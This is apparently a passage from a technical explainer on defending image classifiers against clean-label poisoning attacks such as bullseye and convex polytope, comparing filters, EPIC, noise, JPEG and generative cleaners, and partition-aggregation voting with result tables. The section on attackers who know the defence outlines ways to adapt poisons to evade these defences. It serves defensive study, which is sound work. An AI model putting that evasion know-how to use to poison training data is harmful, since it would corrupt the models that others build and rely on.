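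An adversarially trained extractor is trained on pictures altered to fool it, which makes its features less sensitive to small pixel changes. Using one stopped nearly every attack, but accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. The victim would also have to train such an extractor or find one to download.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the two filters against both polytope attacks, using a frozen extractor and 500 training images. The table shows results for the nearest-neighbour filter.

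| Poisons | k | Bullseye: poisons removed | Bullseye: success rate | Convex: poisons removed | Convex: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no filter | 0 | 42.5% | 0 | 37.25% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 6.75% |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 14.75% | 4.6 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 4.8 | 1.25% | 4.9 | 0% |
| 5 | 12 | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| 10 | no filter | 0 | 57.75% | 0 | 51.25% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 26.5% | 9.3 | 2.25% |
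| 10 | 18 | 9.5 | 3% | 9.6 | 0% |
| 10 | 22 | 9.9 | 0.25% | 9.6 | 0% |

With k at 4 or more, the filter also removed 21 to 23 clean pictures, or less than 5% of the training set. This number hardly changed as k grew, so a victim loses little by choosing a large k. Most of the pictures the filter removes are clean, though. With five poisons, only about one in five of the removed pictures was a poison.

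Bullseye polytope's poisons survive a nearest-neighbour defence with a small k more often than convex polytope's, apparently because they are more often each other's nearest neighbours. Stopping five poisons takes a k of about 10, and stopping ten takes about 20. This doubling fits that explanation, and there would be no obvious reason for it if nearby clean pictures were protecting the poisons.

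The class-centre filter has to discard more training data. When it removed 10% of each class, five-poison attacks succeeded only 0.25% of the time for bullseye polytope and 0.75% for convex polytope. With ten poisons, the same setting let 37.5% of bullseye polytope attacks and 21.5% of convex polytope attacks succeed, and the filter had to remove a fifth of the training set to stop them.

The filter is good at finding these poisons, but it has to remove the same share of every class. At the 10% setting with ten poisons, it removed five ships, all of them poisons, along with 45 clean pictures from the other nine classes. Removing a sixth poison would mean removing a sixth picture from every other class too.

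With 25 poisons among 50 ship pictures, removing 40% of the data lowered bullseye polytope's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that removing clean pictures gives the remaining poisons more influence. The poisons also pull the class centre towards themselves.

The nearest-neighbour filter misses most poisons when they outnumber the pictures in the target's class. It also does worse when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because there is then no cluster of correctly labelled pictures around the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with photographs of flowers as targets and 25 poisons labelled "ship". With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, although the same setting stopped it completely for ordinary CIFAR-10 targets. Stopping the flower attack required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean pictures.

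### Changing how the victim trains

EPIC, a method by Yang and colleagues, looks for poisons during training instead of beforehand. It represents each picture by its gradient, which describes how training on that picture would change the network. In each class, it chooses representative pictures and assigns every picture to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative that has no other pictures assigned to it. It repeats this every few passes through the data, because poisons become isolated as training proceeds.

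In Yang and colleagues' tests, EPIC cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with a frozen extractor and from 80% to 0% when the victim retrained the whole network. Accuracy rose very slightly in both cases.

EPIC was also compared with adversarial training on poisons, in which the victim makes new poisons during training and mixes them into the data so that the network learns to resist them. The test used bullseye polytope attacks on networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet.

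| Defence | Success rate | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 61.8% | 1 hour |
| Adversarial training on poisons | 0% | 53.5% | 7 hours |
| EPIC | 0% | 57.5% | 1 hour |

The test used only ten poisoned datasets, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. It therefore gives better evidence of the defences' drawbacks than of how completely they stop the poisons.

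Liu and colleagues add noise to every training picture. Their reasoning is that a poison has to match the target's features closely, so even a small disturbance can ruin the match. For each picture x, they look for the noise n that minimises

D(f(x + n), f(x)) − λ‖n‖,

where f gives the network's predicted probabilities and D measures how much the noise changes them. The second term rewards large noise, up to a cap of 16 steps per colour value. The result is the strongest noise that barely affects the network's prediction. The victim then adds a further layer of random noise, which changes at every training step.

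With a frozen extractor, adding noise lowered bullseye polytope's success rate from 100% to 35%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. Much of the drop in accuracy is probably because a frozen extractor can't learn to ignore the noise.

Strong data augmentation also disturbs poisons, by blending two training images or pasting part of one over another. Most published results are for other attacks, so its effect on the polytope attacks is uncertain.

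### Cleaning the pictures

A victim can also keep every picture and try to erase the attacker's changes. If the cleaned poisons are close to their base images, their features return to those of ordinary daggers and no longer surround the target's features.

*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cleans pictures with generative models trained on other pictures. One version uses an energy-based model, which gives lower scores to more natural-looking pictures. It changes each picture in many small steps to lower its score, adding a little random noise each time. The other version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it. After about 150 steps of the first method or 75 of the second, a cleaned poison was closer to its base image than to the poisoned version.

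The table gives bullseye polytope's success rate, followed by the victim's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Defence | Whole network retrained | Frozen extractor, unknown to attacker | Frozen extractor, known to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% / 89.8% | 93.75% / 83.6% | 98% / 70.1% |
| EPIC | 42% / 82.0% | 66.7% / 84.3% | 63% / 60.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' noise | 8% / 87.8% | 33.3% / 85.2% | 19% / 60.9% |
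| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.4% | 0% / 92.4% | 8% / 50.4% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 91.5% | 0% / 93.8% | 9% / 54.5% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 0% / 87.5% | 0% / 92.4% | 6% / 65.0% |

EPIC did far worse here than in Yang and colleagues' own tests, possibly because there were so many poisons. They made up 10% of the training data in the first two tests, which had ten classes, and 1% in the third, which had 100. In a balanced dataset, that is as many pictures as a whole class contains. EPIC looks for pictures that are isolated within their class, so it has little to compare the poisons with if nearly the whole class is poisoned. In the second test, diffusion cleaning raised accuracy by ten percentage points, which fits this explanation because a ten-class model would gain about that much by recovering one lost class. EPIC may therefore still work well against a handful of poisons.

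Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, stopped the attack about as well as PureGen and took almost no extra time. Its main drawback was a 20-percentage-point drop in accuracy on the 100-class test, compared with 5 points for PureGen's energy-based model. Cleaning CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 with the diffusion model, while training a classifier took 3,690. The victim only has to clean each dataset once, but also has to train or obtain the generative model.

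In 2025, Branch and colleagues proposed PureVQ-GAN, which cleans each picture in one pass, making it over 50 times faster than cleaners that take hundreds of steps. It encodes the picture as an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones, and redraws the picture from the result. Small changes to the pixels often don't affect which learned vector is nearest, so redrawing the picture removes them.

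When the victim retrained the whole network, PureVQ-GAN cut bullseye polytope's success rate to 0%, with an accuracy of 91.4%. JPEG compression also cut it to 0%, with an accuracy one percentage point lower. Branch and colleagues' figures for the older defences match those in *PureGen* exactly, so the two papers are not independent evidence about those defences.

### Learning from poisons already found

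Han and colleagues (2026) assume that an investigation has already identified a few poisons, along with some pictures known to be clean. Their method, SAGE, compares every other training picture with these examples, using a feature extractor trained on a separate dataset. If sⱼ is a picture's similarity to example j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean example, the picture's score is

Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ).

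A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar examples. When τ = 10, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to one known poison and 0.5 to each of ten clean examples still scores about 0.85.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons for each of three attacks, including bullseye polytope. It kept attack success rates at 5% or less and discarded under 2% of the training data. Up to 20 poisons remained, more than the five used in the original attack. But bullseye polytope only makes the average of all 500 poisons match the target, so the few that remain need not surround it.

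Finding the first poisons is difficult because human inspectors are bad at spotting them. SAGE is therefore better suited to a victim who has already discovered an attack than to the marketplace's employee, who has no reason to suspect one.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects a particular defence can design poisons to get past it, but the tests above used standard poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know about the filters. Yang and colleagues include a knowledgeable attacker in their threat model and discuss attacks adapted to EPIC, but do not test any. Bhat and colleagues took their poisons from earlier work.

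The simplest way for an attacker to adapt to the nearest-neighbour filter is to post more poisons. At k = 10, bullseye polytope's success rate rose from 0% with five poisons to 26.5% with ten, and making the extra five took almost no more time. An attacker could also push the poisons closer together in feature space, so that they crowd out other neighbours, but this would shrink their convex hull and make the attack less likely to work on an unseen network.

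Bullseye polytope already averages over random dropout draws, and it could average over random noise in the same way. Liu and colleagues argue that random noise is very hard to adapt to because there are far too many possible patterns for an attacker to prepare for, but an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. They tested an attacker who used random noise while making poisons, but only with Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack. Its success rate against their defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%, roughly one standard deviation, so the test doesn't settle whether attackers can adapt to the noise.

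An attacker might get past cleaning methods by running each poison through a copy of the cleaner while making it. JPEG compression and PureVQ-GAN both round to fixed values, which gives the optimiser no useful direction for changing the pixels. Peri and colleagues describe how attackers overcame similar obstacles in defences against adversarial examples by substituting smooth approximations. Branch and colleagues say attackers cannot bypass PureVQ-GAN's rounding step, but they did not test such an attack.

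### Voting among separately trained models

Deep partition aggregation, a defence Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, comes with a guarantee that holds however the attacker makes the poisons. The victim divides the training pictures into separate groups, trains one model on each group and takes a vote among their predictions. The rule for assigning a picture to a group depends only on that picture, so adding a poison changes one group and therefore at most one vote.

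Suppose the leading label has a votes and the next has b. In the worst case, each added poison moves one vote from the first label to the second. The result can't change if the number of poisons r satisfies

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2.

If the marketplace divides its 2,000 pictures into 50 groups of 40 and the seller's photograph gets 34 votes for "kitchen knife" and 16 for "dagger", adding eight poisons cannot change the label, but a ninth could produce a tie. Replacing a picture may count as two changes, because it can affect both the group that loses the old picture and the group that gains the new one.

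The guarantee still holds with a shared pretrained extractor if the extractor stays frozen and does not depend on the new training data. Each poison can then affect only the final layer trained on its own group. The guarantee fails if the victim fine-tunes the extractor on all the pictures before dividing them into groups, because one poison could then influence every vote. It also does not cover poisons in the extractor's pretraining data. A victim who wants to retrain the whole network can give each group its own copy, but must then train, store and run 50 networks.

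The protection against the polytope attacks is probably stronger than the guarantee. Five poisons assigned at random to 50 groups all land in different groups about 81% of the time. Each final layer is then trained on at most one poison, which can't surround the target by itself.

Splitting the training data into groups leaves each model with very little to learn from, and Yang and colleagues include ensembles among the defences that often reduce accuracy significantly. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if there are more than twice as many groups as poisons. With 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, this requires over 1,000 groups of fewer than 50 pictures each, or about five per class on CIFAR-10. A linear layer on top of a good feature extractor may still be accurate when trained on so few pictures, but a network trained from scratch would not.
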